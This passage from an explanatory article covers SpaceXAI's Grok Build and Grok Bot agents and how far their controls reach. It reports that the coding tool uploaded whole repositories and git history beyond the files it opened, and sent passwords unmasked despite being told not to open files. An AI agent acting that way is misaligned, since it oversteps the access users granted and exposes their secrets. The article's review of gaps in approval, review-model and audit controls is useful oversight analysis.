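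For a second test, the researcher planted a marked file in a real project and told the agent not to open any files. The upload still included the marked file and the project's history, which can still contain passwords that programmers have deleted. When the agent did open a file of passwords, it sent them unmasked.

The tests used fake passwords, but the tool may have uploaded some users' real ones. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory and reported that it uploaded their password database, documents and photos. Turning off "Improve the model", the setting users would naturally have tried, did not stop uploads. It only prevented SpaceXAI from training on the data. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

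The researcher cautioned that the tests do not prove that SpaceXAI trained on the code, and The Hacker News (2026) adds that they do not show that staff read it. But this was not normal behavior for a coding agent. In the same researcher's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent only the files they opened.

SpaceXAI reacted quickly. The uploads stopped on 13 July without users installing an update, so the company must have changed a setting on its servers. Musk promised that all the uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted". By 15 July, SpaceXAI had turned off data retention by default and published the tool's source code. Willison found that the remains of the upload feature in that code seemed to be disabled. SpaceXAI also said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploading, which is hard to reconcile with the researcher's test unless the company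 meant a different setting.

SpaceXAI did not explain why it had collected whole repositories. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* lists other open questions, including how many people the uploads affected and how a customer could confirm the deletion. Affected programmers had to replace their passwords and keys, since deletion doesn't prove that nobody had already used them.

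Grok Build had another leak in November, with a different cause. Its users could build small apps and share them online, and by default anyone with the link could open one. קאהאן reports that the security company Claroc found 37,571 of these apps, almost 95% of them open to anybody. Claroc estimated that between 650 and 800 held highly sensitive information. One listed more than 3,500 employees of a hospital network. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) names SpaceXAI itself among those affected by what appears to be the same problem.

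Neither case shows that Grok Bot collects too much data. The July test worked because Grok Build ran on the researcher's own machine, where its traffic was easy to record. But Grok Bot runs on Cursor's computers, so an ordinary customer can't run the same check and has to trust the company's description of what it collects.

### What SpaceXAI's controls prevent

eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* pointed out that when Grok Bot launched in August, SpaceXAI had not published documentation on borrowed logins, action logs, approval policies or ways to undo a Bot's work. On 3 September, twelve days before the livestream, SpaceXAI opened the product to large organisations with what it called "access, network, and audit controls". The fullest manuals date from November, so some details below may be newer than the livestream.

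| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud computer | Bots reaching other users' computers, or the user's own without permission | One user's Bots share files and open accounts |
| Protected logins | The model seeing saved passwords | A Bot can do whatever the signed-in user can do |
| Approvals and Auto Review | Some risky actions going ahead unseen | The reviewer is a model and can be wrong |
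| Network policy | Bots sending data to sites outside an approved list | Every site is allowed until an administrator sets a policy |
| Audit logs | Nothing directly, but they help trace who changed access or created a Bot | They do not cover the work Bots do |
| Action Recording | Nothing directly, but it helps trace which tools a Bot used | It is off by default and omits the text of messages |
| Inference hooks | Text that fails the customer's own security check reaching the model | They do not check the Bot's actions |
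| Zero data retention | Model providers keeping requests and answers | Providers may keep material that their safety systems flag |

Auto Review, the second model that checks a Bot's actions, decides whether each one can go ahead or needs a person's approval. According to SpaceXAI, it doesn't check changes to a Bot's memory or most changes to settings. It is on by default, but users can switch it off unless their administrator has made it compulsory. A Bot shared by a team also skips the review in any chat where nobody can answer an approval request, unless the administrator has enforced the review, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*.

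Some of the other controls have gaps that an administrator could easily miss. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* warns that blocking an app doesn't block its website, so a Bot that has lost its connection to a sales database could still open the database in its browser. A list of approved sites doesn't apply to connected apps until the administrator turns on a separate switch. SpaceXAI describes the alternative, a list of blocked sites, as "best effort, not a security boundary".

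A Bot never sees a saved password, but in the Grok Bot app it can see a saved card's number and security code and pay with the card without asking each time. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* tells people who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

Action Recording would help a company investigate a mistake by showing that a Bot sent a message and whether a person or Auto Review allowed it. To find out what the Bot wrote, someone would have to look in the mailbox or the app. None of these controls can undo a completed action, and customers can't restore a cloud computer to an earlier state.

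A small company can't get the strongest controls. Only Enterprise customers can set a network policy, see audit logs, record actions, use inference hooks or make Auto Review compulsory. On the cheaper Teams plan, Grok Bot is on for every member, with no switch to turn it off. A new company with three founders would probably use that plan or individual accounts, and would depend mostly on the founders' own settings and attention. Palmer, Tan and Sadanani worked for Grok's maker and may have had better protection than the founders they were trying to inspire.

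### Do people keep reading approval requests?

An approval step protects a company only if someone reads the request before approving it. This matters more than usual with Grok Bot because SpaceXAI designed it so that users watch the remote screen less. The approval card may be the only part of a job that a user looks at before the job takes effect.

If a user has 12 Bots that each make ten requests a day, and reading each card carefully takes 30 seconds, the user would spend an hour a day on approvals. Most of the requests would be harmless, since the user asked for the work, and a person who has approved the last fifty has little reason to expect a problem with the next.

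Research on older kinds of permission request suggests that many people stop reading them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) studied the screens that listed what a phone app requested access to. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list when they installed an app, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

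But a warning's design can make a large difference to whether people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. People ignored only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Neither study involved agents. A browser warning tells people to stop, while an approval card asks them to let their own work continue, so if anything the card should be easier to approve without checking.

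SpaceXAI's response is to ask for approval less often. Auto Review lets most actions run without an approval card, and some of the remaining cards carry a specific warning, such as "This can't be undone". This should make people more likely to read each card properly, but it also means that a model, rather than a person, decides which actions need one.

The "Always allow" button is also risky because it saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking the user. One careless click can affect much more than the action being approved. Auto Review can still stop an action that matches the rule, and a user's "Ask first" rules take priority. SpaceXAI recommends narrow rules and warns against broad ones such as "allow everything in the browser".

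### Praise for the product, distrust of the company

Many users have decided the benefits are worth giving agents access to their accounts. Claire Vo, for example, was glad to connect all of hers. SpaceXAI claimed in September that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot since its launch, and that a procurement Bot had found tens of thousands of dollars in savings.

Others like what they hear about the product but don't want its maker to have their data. The software developer Michael Tsai, who collected reactions on his blog on 28 September, wrote, "I don’t trust xAI (or Meta) with my data". He also thought that Apple's rival assistant couldn't do very much, and guessed that most people would "throw caution to the wind" to get results. Dare Obasanjo, whom Tsai quotes, faced "a real dilemma" because people whose technical judgment he respects had praised Grok Bot, but he refuses on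 principle to use it because the Grok chatbot had previously called itself "MechaHitler".

These are individual opinions and don't show how common either view is. But the July uploads give the distrust a factual basis. Better approval cards wouldn't address it, because approving a Bot's actions doesn't limit what the company does with data it already holds.

### Who answers for a Bot's emails, contracts and mistakes?

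Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the customer is "solely responsible" for the charges, commitments and messages that result from a Bot's actions, including actions the customer did not intend or authorise. Approvals and Auto Review are "aids only", and Cursor accepts no liability when they fail to stop something. The main exception is harm that Cursor directly causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cursor also keeps its duties over personal data.

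The customer must also use "appropriate human review" before a Bot contacts outsiders, moves money, deletes data or makes a legal commitment. But in its launch post, SpaceXAI promised Bots that finish jobs end to end and "only come back when something needs your approval". A customer who takes that literally and lets a Bot email clients overnight without review could be breaking the terms.

Under its *Third-party bot terms*, SpaceXAI does not check that Bots designed by third parties are safe, and it takes no responsibility for what they do or the data they access.

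These terms bind only the customer and the provider, not an outsider such as a client to whom a Bot promised a discount. The main US rule for contracts comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Under its official commentary, such an agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely by showing that nobody read the Bot's message, although it can still use ordinary defences, such as the law on mistakes.

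In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a false statement by its chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but a company whose Bot did something wrong would want to make the same argument.

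California, where the livestream took place, bars a similar defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. Because the law covers developers as well as users, an injured outsider might also have a claim against a Bot's maker, regardless of the maker's contract with its customer.

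Marketing emails come under the federal CAN-SPAM Act, which requires honest subject lines and a working way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission warns in its compliance guide that a company can't contract away its legal responsibility by hiring another firm to send its marketing. A company that uses a Bot instead has even less grounds to blame someone else.

Founders who haven't yet registered a company could face these claims personally. In the United States, people who run a business together for profit without registering it are usually legally partners, and each can be liable for the business's debts. A Bot can start emailing customers on the first morning, so founders should register the company before they let it send anything.
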